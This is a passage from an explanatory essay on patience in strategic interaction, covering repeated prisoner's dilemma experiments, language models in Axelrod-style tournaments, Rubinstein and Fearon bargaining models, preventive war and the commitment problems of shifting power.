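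Players' inexperience helps explain the weak early results. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices, to estimate how experienced players would have behaved in Roth and Murnighan's 1978 game. In players' first game, raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases predicted cooperation from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%.

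A high continuation probability does not guarantee cooperation. At a probability of 0.875, first-round cooperation in the seventh game reached 86% in one treatment but was no higher than 35% in another, where players lost much more by cooperating against a defector. Cooperation was both an equilibrium and risk dominant in each treatment. A known last round also does not always matter as much as it did for Dal Bó. In one public-good experiment mentioned in the survey, average contributions were no higher when the ending was random than when it was known. About the pooled data, 40% of the papers share an author with the survey, but the survey reports that its main results hold in other researchers' data.

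In all of these experiments, a higher δ means a higher chance of another round, so the results do not show that naturally patient people cooperate more.

### Language models in repeated dilemmas

Payne and Alloui-Cros put language models into tournaments like Axelrod's, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each tournament in the main series began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and of two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase. Before each move, the models received the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that the match would end after that round. They then had to give reasons and choose a move.

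Ending probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75% correspond to continuation probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The grim-trigger threshold is 0.5, so retaliation can support cooperation at the first two values but not at 0.25. The models cooperated at these rates:

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% chance of ending | 75% chance of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
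| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but GPT-4o mini cooperated most when retaliation was least likely. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase and Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places. In a separate tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each cooperated 96% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%.

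Tit-for-tat did not repeat its earlier success. In the 10% tournament with the older models, it started and finished with two copies, while grim trigger grew to five. A strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one grew to six. How well a retaliatory strategy does depends on the other players as well as on the chance of meeting again.

The stated reasons often mentioned the horizon. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models classify a random tenth of nearly 32,000 explanations. By their overall count, about 95% of the Gemini models' explanations referred to the remaining length of the game, at least implicitly, compared with 76% for the OpenAI models. Their breakdown by tournament gives lower rates:

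| Chance of ending | Gemini explanations mentioning the horizon | OpenAI explanations mentioning the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 58% |
| 25% | 55% | 43% |
| 75% | 99% | 30% |

The 30% figure is based on only ten explanations. At a 25% chance of ending, Gemini models cooperated less often when they mentioned the horizon (63% of cases) than when they did not (82%). OpenAI models cooperated slightly more often when they mentioned it (82%) than when they did not (78%).

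Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' written reasoning shapes their decisions. In one explanation, where the match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrongly calculated that it would last four rounds on average, rather than 1.33, and then chose to cooperate. This fits their view, but a single error can't show that the reasoning caused the choice, and neither can a correlation between explanations and moves. Frequent mentions of the horizon are also unsurprising, because the prompt gave the ending probability and asked for reasons.

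The researchers ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies gained and lost copies, so part of the difference between conditions may come from the opponents. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and most were small, inexpensive versions whose makers have since released more capable ones. Still, the contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini shows that two models can respond in opposite ways to the same payoffs and ending probability.

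## Patience and delay in bargaining

The repeated prisoner's dilemma takes the terms of cooperation as given. Rivals who could enforce many different deals must first agree on one, and each wants the deal that favours its own side. They can trade offers or wait for the other to give in, but both go without the benefits of a deal until they agree.

### Taking turns to make offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this problem in 1982. Two players divide a good of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 either accepts it or refuses and makes a counteroffer one period later. They keep alternating offers until one of them accepts, and neither gets anything before then. Player 1 has the discount factor δ1, player 2 has δ2, and each knows the other's.

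Let x be the share player 1 gets when it makes the offer, and y the share player 2 gets when it makes the offer. If player 2 refuses, it can get y next period, which is worth δ2y now. Player 1 must offer that much and has no reason to offer more, so

x = 1 − δ2y

By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ1x. Substituting this into the first equation gives x = 1 − δ2 + δ1δ2x, and therefore

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2)

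If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If the other player's discount factor is 0.5 instead, the proposer gets 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. The impatient player accepts the remaining 0.09 because refusing would bring only 0.18 a period later, which is worth 0.09 to them now.

| Proposer's δ | Responder's δ | Proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
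| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.503 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Going first helps because the other player must wait to make a counteroffer, but this advantage almost disappears when both are patient. Unequal patience affects the split much more. The player with δ = 0.9 gets 0.91 if it proposes and still gets 0.82 if it responds. If the players could exchange offers almost instantly, that player would get about 0.87 whoever went first.

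Although patience changes the shares, the players agree on the first offer whenever both discount factors are below 1. Each knows how much the other loses by waiting, so the proposer can calculate the smallest share the other will accept. Delay makes the good worth less to both, so some split today is always better for both than whatever they would agree on tomorrow. A player can't gain by pretending to be stubborn. Suppose player 2 has δ = 0.9 and threatens to refuse anything below 0.7. If player 1 offers 0.65, player 2 is better off accepting, because even 0.7 next period is worth only 0.63 now.

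Patience can weaken a bargaining position. *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2011) describes a sheriff who demands part of a farmer's harvest and punishes a refusal one period later. The farmer complies only if the demand is no larger than the punishment multiplied by the farmer's discount factor δ. To avoid a loss of 1 next period, a farmer with δ = 0.9 gives up as much as 0.9, while one with δ = 0.5 gives up at most 0.5. The sheriff also spends less on the means of punishment when there is less to extract. If doubling the punishment takes four times the spending, the sheriff's best demand on the impatient farmer is less than a third of the best demand on the patient one.

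In Rubinstein's game, patience makes refusing an offer more attractive because the player gives up something now for a better share later. Patience has the opposite effect on the farmer, who gains now by refusing but suffers later. However, impatience protects the farmer only if the sheriff knows about it before making the demand.

### Holding out for better terms

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models a negotiation in which the players, unlike Rubinstein's, have to find out who will give in first. It combines this with the problem of enforcing the agreement they reach.

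In the first phase, two states can choose between only two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. For example, two governments might both want a trade agreement but disagree over whether it should include a particular concession. The states fight a war of attrition, in which each chooses how long to hold out for its preferred deal, and both bear the losses from not cooperating until one concedes.

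In the second phase, the states play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chosen deal sets the reward for cooperating. Both use grim trigger, so patience and quick detection again make cheating less tempting. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the side with the smaller share has less to lose by cheating. Suppose undetected cheating yields 2, mutual defection yields −1, and the good being divided is worth 1. A state that gets half the good then needs a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 over the time it takes to detect cheating, while a state that gets a fifth needs at least 0.6.

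When the states bargain, they consider which deals they could enforce in this second phase. If they can enforce neither deal, they have no reason to negotiate seriously. If they can enforce only one, they can agree on it at once because there is no other deal to hold out for. They contest the terms when they are patient enough to enforce either deal.

The length of the contest follows from a short calculation. Suppose each state would get w per year from its worse deal and w + g from its better one, and that each year without a deal costs it c. A state that holds out therefore gives up w + c per year. If its rival concedes, it gains an extra g in every later year, which is worth g/ρ at a discount rate of ρ. In an equilibrium with delay, neither state knows exactly when the other will quit, and each is indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. The rate at which its rival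 concedes, multiplied by g/ρ, must then equal w + c. Each state thus concedes at a yearly rate of ρ(w + c)/g, and because either concession ends the contest, the average wait is

g/(2ρ(w + c))

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 per year, the worse deal is worth 0, and each state loses 5 per year without a deal. With a discount rate of 10% (a δ of about 0.9), the states take one year on average to agree, and the chance that they agree within the first year is about 63%. With a discount rate of 1% (a δ of about 0.99), they take ten years on average, and that chance falls to about 10%. More patient states value the better deal more, so the expected standoff must be longer for the losses from holding out to balance the benefits.

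These figures come from the least efficient equilibrium. In other equilibria, one state may concede immediately, with some probability or for certain. In the least efficient one, each state expects no more than it would get by conceding at the start, whatever the discount rate, so the contest uses up the whole advantage of the better deal. A ten-year wait at 1% uses up about the same share of the states' discounted future as a one-year wait at 10%, but people go without a deal for ten times as long.

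A limited time horizon has the opposite effect to patience. If the benefits of cooperation will disappear after a certain date, an earlier date leaves states less time to enjoy better terms, so they concede sooner on average.

Patience also lengthens the wait when each state knows only how much it loses itself by going without a deal. Suppose these losses are equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2 per year, and the deals are again worth 1 and 0. At a discount rate of 10%, a state that loses 2 per year concedes at once, one that loses 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one that loses 1.1 holds out for about 17. Halving the discount rate doubles these periods. A state shows that its losses are low by holding out, and more patient states must hold out longer to show this.

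The restriction to two deals is the weakest part of the argument, because states can usually split the difference. Fearon suggests that new offers may be hard to produce when ministries and interest groups at home have to approve each one. He concedes that if the states could offer any division and knew each other's costs, they would normally agree at once, as in Rubinstein's game. With private information, the result depends on the model. Under fairly restrictive conditions, including that only one side makes offers, agreement comes almost immediately as the costs of delay approach zero. Other models that allow any division have equilibria in which the expected delay grows without limit.

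Some standoffs also carry a risk of disaster that neither side controls. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) study a war of attrition in which each side chooses how far to escalate before conceding. The side that concedes gets 1, its rival gets 1 plus a bonus for prevailing, and both get nothing if disaster comes first. Each side has a private estimate of its own bonus. The chance of surviving further escalation works like a discount factor, just as a continuation probability does.

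Larger bonuses make both sides hold out longer. If each side's estimate of its bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formula implies a 13% chance of disaster, which rises to 21% if the range is 0 to 2. Making each step of escalation more dangerous does not change these figures, because both sides concede sooner to compensate. But the risk falls if both sides learn more about their own bonuses without expecting larger ones on average. A side that discovers it has little to gain concedes early, which ends the confrontation.

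As with the costs of war, whether patience raises the risk of disaster depends on how long the effects last. Patience raises the risk if the winner's bonus is permanent and the damage is temporary, but not if both are permanent.

### Trade rounds and arms control

Fearon finds signs of attrition in negotiations under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a treaty whose members bargained over trade rules in rounds lasting several years. In the Kennedy Round, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. In the Uruguay Round, they let even such deadlines pass. Talks on farm subsidies collapsed in December 1990, and an extension to June 1993 expired without agreement while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down. Fearon argues that the parties bargained so hard because they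 expected the result to bind them.

Other studies Fearon cites also found more trouble over terms than over cheating. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne saw little evidence that fear of broken promises hampered the economic negotiations at the 1978 Bonn summit. But Fearon points out that such evidence is biased. Governments that expect cheating may never begin serious talks, so a sample of negotiations leaves out the cases in which enforcement was the main obstacle.

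To reduce this bias, he looks at all of US–Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, including the years without serious talks. Both governments expected to face each other for a long time, but monitoring was poor at first. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it expected the inspectors to spy. Nikita Khrushchev explained this to the American diplomat Averell Harriman by saying that a mouse in a room with cheese will always go for the cheese. The two governments first bargained seriously over nuclear tests that each could detect from a distance, and they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Satellites then let them count missiles without inspectors. In the talks that led to the 1972 agreements on strategic arms, they mainly disputed which missiles to count and how many each side could keep.

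Poor monitoring did hinder cooperation before satellites, but Fearon argues that disagreement over its terms was the larger obstacle even in the 1950s. In June 1955, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Dulles was reasoning like someone in a war of attrition, who accepts the cost of an arms race because he expects the other side to give in first.

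The political scientist Matthew Evangelista interprets the same period differently. He believes most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could realistically have reached. If so, there was no deal to hold out for. Both accounts predict years without an agreement, so the length of the standoff does not show which is right. The memo supports Fearon's account of Dulles, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the government.

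To examine whether more patient states wait longer to settle, Fearon uses the expected life of an agreement as a rough stand-in for patience, since discount rates are hard to measure. Border settlements and constitutions should last for generations, and disputes over them often drag on, as with the Kuril Islands, which Russia and Japan both claim. Governments usually agree much faster on a joint intervention in currency markets or a statement about a hostage crisis. The pattern fits his model, but territory and constitutions also involve larger stakes, and in civil wars neither side may trust the other to share power. He presents the comparison as preliminary.

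The argument implies that governments may find it harder to agree on the rules of an international institution if they expect it to last. When many states negotiate, however, they can threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out. When negotiations with Britain stalled during the talks on the Single European Act, a treaty to complete the European common market, France and Germany raised the prospect of a separate free trade area. A state that might be left out has to discount the benefits of waiting by that risk.

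### When one side gains from delay

Waiting hurt both sides in the models so far, but sometimes one side benefits from it. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1993), in *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis*, built their model around a hypothetical hijacking. Palestinian hijackers force an airliner bound for Israel to land in Cairo and demand the release of prisoners. The longer the crisis lasts, the more publicity they get, while Israel's position worsens. The two sides take turns making offers, but Israel can end the talks by storming the plane, and the hijackers can end them by blowing it up.

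The model measures the effect of delay in prisoners rather than with discount factors. Each period of delay is as good for the hijackers as the release of a fixed number of extra prisoners, and as bad for Israel as releasing a fixed number more. Although the hijackers gain from delay, any agreement comes in the first or second period if both sides know each other's preferences. Israel will attack if it expects a deal worse than an attack, and the hijackers prefer a deal to an attack. The terms therefore depend mainly on how many prisoners Israel would release to avoid having to attack.

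Suppose Israel would rather attack than release more than 100 prisoners in the first period or 99 in the second. Each period of delay benefits the hijackers as much as the release of 5 more prisoners, and hurts Israel as much as releasing 10 more. If the hijackers make the first offer, they ask for 100 and Israel accepts. If Israel goes first, it has to offer 105, because the hijackers would gain from the extra period and Israel can't attack until they have made a counteroffer. Making the first offer is an advantage in Rubinstein's game, but here it hurts the side that loses from delay.

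If the hijackers gained more from each period than Israel lost, a suitable later deal could leave both better off than a deal now. Even then, the threat of an attack limits the delay to one period. Kraus and Wilkenfeld doubt that real crises would end so quickly and expect longer delays when the sides do not know each other's preferences.

Force itself can be a way to gain time. In the model by Spaniel and colleagues, a weak and impatient side may fight a war it expects to lose because it holds most of the good until the war ends. The length of the war affects this incentive in two ways. Take the earlier example in which A would win with probability 0.9 but hold only 0.1 of the good during the war, each side pays 0.1 per year to fight, and A's δ is 0.95 while B's is 0.8. They can settle only if the shares they require add up to 1 or less:

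| Length of war | Share A requires | Share B requires | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 7 years | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.28 |
| 20 years | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 30 years | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

In a longer war, B keeps its large share for longer, so the minimum it will accept to settle is higher. A will accept less because its likely victory is further away. As the length of the war increases, B's minimum at first rises faster than A's falls, and the gap is widest for a war of seven years. For wars longer than that, B's minimum hardly changes because B gives so little weight to distant years, while A's continues to fall. They can settle again if the war would last 30 years.

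As a war's expected length increases, the range of conditions that lead to war first grows and then shrinks. The most dangerous length, at which this range is widest, depends on patience. It would be 13 years if A's discount factor (δ) were 0.99. Spaniel and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that wars fought for this reason should cluster around that length. In an extension of the model, war can still be unavoidable even when the two sides are free to renegotiate as they fight.

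### Trading early shares for later ones

Unequal patience can also allow a deal that equally patient agents could not make. Suppose that two agents, one with δ = 0.5 and the other with δ = 0.9, share a good that yields 1 in every period. If they always split the yield equally, the impatient agent values its share at 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.0, and the patient agent values its share at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.0.

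Now suppose the impatient agent takes everything in the first two periods and the patient agent takes everything afterwards. The impatient agent gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The patient agent gets 1 in every period after the second, which is worth 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1 at the start. Both do better because each gives up periods that matter less to it than to the other.

By period three, the impatient agent has already received everything the deal will give it, so it loses nothing by breaking the agreement. If it has an even chance of winning a war and fighting reduces its payoff once by 0.4, fighting is worth 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 to it, compared with zero for keeping the agreement. The patient agent can foresee this. If it gave up the first two periods and then had to fight on the same terms, it would get only about 3.7, so it prefers the equal split.

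In 1999, the game theorists Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed that two players with different discount factors in a repeated game can trade payoffs across time to reach combinations that equally patient players could not. However, some of these trades cannot survive as equilibria, however patient both players are. The threat of retaliation does little to enforce such a trade, because the less patient player must make the later sacrifice and also cares less about later punishment.

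A smaller trade can still work. Suppose the impatient agent takes the whole good for two periods and then keeps 0.3 of it in every later period. From period three onwards, its share is worth 0.6, as much as it could get by fighting, so it has no reason to break the deal. At the start, the deal is worth 1.65 to the impatient agent and 5.67 to the patient one, more than either would get from splitting the good equally.

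## Shifting power and preventive war

A promise of later concessions is hard to believe when the side making it is growing stronger, because that side can reopen the deal once it is strong enough to demand more. Its rival would then face worse odds in a war, so the rival may prefer to fight now. Political scientists call this preventive war, and the standard example is Germany in 1914, which feared Russia's growth. Fearon showed that a preventive war can start even when both sides agree on how strong each is and will become.

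### Fearon's condition

A and B are again in Fearon's never-ending dispute over a good that yields 1 per period. In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts the rest or starts a war, which reduces B's payoff by c once. A would win a war with probability q1 in the first period and with a higher probability, q2, in every later period.

The solution works backward from the second period. From then on, war is worth (1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − c to B, so A demands q2 + c(1 − δ) in each of these periods, the most B will accept rather than fight.

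In the first period B's odds are still good, and war is worth (1 − q1)/(1 − δ) − c. If B accepts a share y instead, it gets y now and the equivalent of a war at worse odds one period later:

y + δ[(1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − c]

A cannot offer more than the whole good, so y is at most 1. B therefore rejects every offer if

(1 − q1)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[(1 − q2)/(1 − δ) − c]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

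1 − q1 − c(1 − δ) > 1 − δq2 − δc(1 − δ)

The 1s cancel, and the two cost terms combine into c(1 − δ)². What remains is Fearon's condition:

δq2 − q1 > c(1 − δ)²

To see why even the whole good may not be enough, it helps to solve for the smallest share that B would accept in the first period:

(1 − q1) − c(1 − δ) + δ(q2 − q1)/(1 − δ)

The first two terms are what B would require if the odds never changed. The last term compensates B for its decline by adding up the losses of q2 − q1 of the good that B will suffer in every later period. This term grows without limit as δ approaches 1, but A still has only one period's good to hand over.

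Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and war costs B 0.2:

| B's δ | Value of war now | Value of the later periods if B accepts | Share B needs in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.13 | 0.56 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 6.80 | 2.52 | 4.28 |

At δ = 0.5, B needs the whole good to accept peace. Above that, B fights whatever A offers. A shift in power can therefore close the bargaining range completely, whereas patience only narrows it when the odds of winning stay the same. If the costs of war are one-off, even a tiny shift can lead a very patient B to fight. For example, a rise in A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.51 leads to war once δ exceeds about 0.981.

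Only B's discount factor appears in the condition, but patience on A's side favours peace, because A makes a sacrifice in the first period to avoid war. If B's δ is 0.45, B needs about 0.92 of the good in the first period. An A that cares only about the present would fight, because it would keep 0.08 under the deal and get 0.1 from war. An A with δ = 0.5 would prefer to make the concession.

The war is wasteful for both sides. At δ = 0.7, both would prefer a permanent division that gave B 0.7 of the good to a war in the first period. But A could get 0.64 per period by fighting after the shift, so it would not keep accepting 0.3. As Fearon puts it, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, so B may fight even if it does not fear an attack. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded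 the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting in the second period rather than accepting a smaller share, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no reason to fight in the first period. But once the second period arrives, B is better off accepting the smaller share.

### A laboratory test

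In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested the condition in 2009 using the values in the example. A computer paired students anonymously. One student offered a share of the good, and the other accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost each of them 0.2 and led to a lottery, whose winner received 1 in every round until the game ended. The probability that the game continued after each round served as δ. It was 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other, with 36 subjects in each. Every subject played once against each of the eleven others in the session, then repeated the sequence.

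At δ = 0.3, A should offer 0.73 and B should accept. At δ = 0.7, B should reject everything. The subjects' behaviour differed much less between treatments:

| First-period offers | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, first repetition | 55% | 54% | 0.38 |
| All, second repetition | 51% | 63% | 0.08 |
| At least 0.5, second repetition | 45% | 61% | below 0.05 |
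| At least 0.7, second repetition | 35% | 61% | below 0.01 |

The model predicts no rejections at δ = 0.3. Much of the observed 51% rejection rate probably comes from A mistakenly offering too little. Offers averaged 0.56 in the first repetition and 0.63 in the second, and B should reject anything below 0.73.

Low offers do not explain every rejection, because subjects also rejected 35% of the offers of 0.7 or more. Some of these offers were still slightly too low, but others were high enough to accept. Rejecting those cost subjects little money. Accepting an offer of 0.8 is worth about 0.87 points to B and fighting is worth 0.80, a difference of about seven cents at Tingley's rate of one dollar per point. At δ = 0.7, accepting should have cost them much more. Even an offer of the whole good is worth 0.57 points less than war, yet subjects accepted 37% of first offers in the second repetition.

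The support for Fearon's model therefore comes from the difference between the treatments. The rejection rate in each treatment fits the model poorly, and most of the rejections at δ = 0.3 cannot be called preventive war. The comparison across all offers also understates the effect of δ, because A made higher offers at 0.7. The tests account for repeated choices by the same person but otherwise treat subjects as independent, although the twelve people in each of the six sessions played one another. This further weakens the borderline result for all offers.

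Tingley attributes the widening gap to learning. In a survey after the experiment, subjects in the δ = 0.7 treatment also said they would require larger first-period shares. He then ran this treatment with students in a game theory class, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to reject an offer, but the uncertainty ranged from 5% less likely to 25% more likely, so this result adds little support for his explanation.

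The game must also last long enough for B's lost strength to matter. Tingley notes that the same values would produce no war in a two-period game. At δ = 0.7, fighting in the first of two periods is worth 0.7 × 1.7 − 0.2 = 0.99 to B, while accepting the whole good and then getting its minimum of 0.1 in the second period is worth 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.07. Adding a third period raises the value of war to 1.33 and the value of accepting to only 1.22, so B fights.

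### Large and rapid shifts

Fearon's result depends partly on A making every demand, because A then gets everything the two sides save by avoiding war later. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) derives a condition under which every equilibrium involves costly conflict. Powell (2006) uses the same mechanism to connect preventive war with two other commitment problems, namely first-strike advantages and bargaining over things that affect future power, such as strategic territory. In each case, a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war.

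The condition starts from what A can credibly promise. In the next period A can always fight, so it will never accept less than war would then be worth to it. The most it can promise B today is the total value of the good, now and later, minus the discounted value of that future war to A. If B can get more by fighting now, no deal will satisfy it. In the form Powell gives in his survey of these models, war is unavoidable if

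δ × (A's value of war next period) − (A's value of war now) > total value of the good − (both sides' values of war now)

The left side of the inequality is how much A's position improves. The right side is what the two parties together avoid losing by not fighting. If each party loses 0.2 from war, as in the running example, that total is 0.4. At δ = 0.7, A's position improves by 0.69, which is more than 0.4, so war is unavoidable. At δ = 0.5, it improves by only 0.2, which is less than 0.4.

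The condition holds in this example once δ exceeds about 0.61. Between 0.5 and 0.61, peace depends on how A and B would divide the gain from avoiding war after the shift. B fights in the first period if A would take the whole gain, as in Fearon's model, but is willing to wait if it can claim enough of the gain itself.

Lasting damage makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose that war permanently destroys a fifth of the good and A's chance of winning jumps from 0.4 to 0.6. B could get 0.48 per period by fighting before the jump, and A could get 0.48 by fighting after it. Both sides do better with an equal split in every period, whatever their discount factors. But this split lasts only if B has enough bargaining power to keep its half. If A makes every demand, it will push B down to 0.32 after the jump, so B will fight before the jump if its δ is above about 0.76.

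A slower shift gives the two sides time to adjust. A's chance of winning might rise from 0.3 to 0.7 in several equal steps, with a new offer at each. B then needs compensation only for the next step, because it can still fight later if A stops paying. With a one-off cost of 0.2, the possibilities are:

| B's δ | Largest rise in the first period that A can compensate | Fewest equal steps for a peaceful rise |
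|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.036 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.003 | 132 |

When B is patient, the largest one-period rise in A's chance of winning that avoids war is roughly A's current chance multiplied by B's discount rate. Whether a shift is too rapid therefore depends on how patient the declining side is. If each period is a year, a rise over 20 years is slow enough to avoid war when B's discount factor δ is 0.9, but much too fast when δ is 0.99.

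Political scientists have since asked how often such shifts occur. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts exceedingly rare. Powell also doubts that such shifts in power are common, because a side whose resources shrink can offset part of its decline by spending a larger share of what remains on arms. He finds the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism in US state politics, where a few seats can decide who controls a legislature. Rui de Figueiredo found support for the idea that a party gives the governor a line-item veto to protect its policies when it expects to lose the legislature but can usually win the governorship. Powell warns that this evidence has limited relevance to places with weak institutions, where a shift of a few seats would not transfer so much power.

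These doubts weaken the model most as an explanation of wars between moderately patient states. They matter less if the declining side is so patient that even a gradual shift in power could lead it to fight.

### Paying the declining side enough

The argument depends on a limit on what A can give B in the first period, which is no more than that period's good. At δ = 0.7, B needs 1.57. A would give that much if it could, since it would still have 1.2 in total, compared with 0.8 from war. Powell calls the limit a kind of liquidity constraint, because A will be rich enough later but cannot use that wealth now.

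The cap is lower in bad times because there is less to share. In Powell's model, the size of the good varies from period to period, and war is more likely when the good is small. He finds the same problem in Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of coups. A government of the poor might promise low taxes to a rich elite that can threaten a coup during a recession. But the elite knows that it will probably lose this threat when the economy recovers, and that taxes will then rise. If a temporary tax cut is not enough to make up for the later increase, the elite stages the coup while it can.

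A could try to borrow against its future gains. In the example, the loan it would need grows with B's patience, from 0.57 at δ = 0.7 to 3.28 at δ = 0.9 and about 39 at δ = 0.99. Lenders would also have to believe that A will repay once it is strong, which may be no easier than believing its promises to B. And B might take the money and then attack. Fearon's model rules this out because accepting an offer ends B's chance to fight in that period, but in reality B might spend the payment on its army.

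A could instead give up some of its coming strength. If it capped its chance of winning at about 0.45, B would accept the whole good in the first period rather than fight at δ = 0.7. A would give up more than half of its expected rise and still gain 0.4 compared with war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" in this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack.

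This works only if A can limit its strength reliably. A can give up land and weapons, but a growing population or better technology is harder to give away. A limit on arms helps little if A can rearm in secret or lift the limit later. Tingley cites a model by Thomas Chadefaux in which bargaining over power itself removes the commitment problem, but only if the two sides can divide the sources of power and keep to the division.

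When the disputed good is itself a source of power, a concession can strengthen the other side. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon describes work in which this problem causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer abruptly changes the odds of winning. If the sides can divide the land finely enough, they can adjust in small steps instead of fighting.

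An outside power could also guarantee the original division. At δ = 0.7, a permanent deal must give B at least 0.64 per period, which leaves A with 0.36 or less. After the shift, A could get 0.64 by fighting. The guarantor must therefore threaten A with a loss of at least 0.28 per period, or 0.93 in total. At δ = 0.9 for both sides, the threatened loss must total at least 3.6. The threat must also remain credible for as long as the deal lasts, even if the guarantor's interests change.

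A guarantor that leaves can cause the shift in power it was supposed to prevent. Powell notes that when a third party changes sides, the balance of power between the other two can shift quickly. He cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. Changes in foreign support were associated with the end of the fighting, and most of them did not seem to result from events in the war itself. Outside support can therefore matter a great deal, but neither local side can count on controlling it.

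### How fighting can make peace possible

If a war begins because one side cannot trust the other's promises, it is hard to see why the two would later settle. In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) report that 67 of 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. They argue that fighting can solve the commitment problem by destroying what a side would gain from breaking the peace.

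In their model, power shifts because of surprise attacks rather than one side's growth. Two sides own resources and dispute a prize, and they can settle before each battle. A settlement lasts only if neither side would gain by attacking while the other is unprepared. In their example, each side starts with 30 units and the prize is worth 12. Each side loses 1 unit in every battle, and there is an 18% chance that one side collapses and the other takes everything left. Each side is equally likely to collapse if both fight, but a side caught by surprise bears the full 18% risk.

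The two sides fight twelve battles and then settle if neither has collapsed. By then 48 units remain, 24 for each side. A surprise attack would have an 18% chance of winning 46 units, but if it failed, the war would continue. The attack's expected value would be 23.97 units, slightly less than the 24 from keeping the peace.

One battle earlier, each side would get 25 from an equal split, but a surprise attack would be worth 28.3. Attacking is more attractive at this point because there is more to win, and an attacker who fails can still expect to settle for 24 after that battle. The prospect of a later settlement therefore makes an earlier one harder to sustain. If both sides could commit to fighting to the finish after any surprise attack, they could settle after five battles. This threat is not credible, because both would rather negotiate once an attack had taken place.

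Each side ends up with 24 units, less than the 30 it would have had by giving up the prize at the start. Most wars in this example do not reach a settlement. The chance that both sides survive twelve battles is 0.82¹², or about 9%, far below the proportion of real wars that end without total victory. The example shows that destruction can make peace credible, but it does not explain why negotiated endings are so common. The model also has no discount factor.

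Applying the idea to Fearon's rising rival means assuming that fighting shrinks the disputed good but leaves everything else unchanged, including the coming rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and the cost of a further war. That cost then grows relative to the good. At δ = 0.55, B would accept a deal once fighting had destroyed a little over half of the good. At δ = 0.7, fighting would have to destroy about nine tenths of it.

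## Destroying a rival to end the cost or danger of armed peace

Two rivals may fight even if neither is growing stronger, because peace can be expensive. If they cannot trust each other to disarm, both must keep paying for weapons. A war costs more at first, but the survivor can then stop paying for weapons. It also no longer has to fear a surprise attack, so an agent may want to strike first even if its rival owns nothing it wants.

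### How arms entered the models

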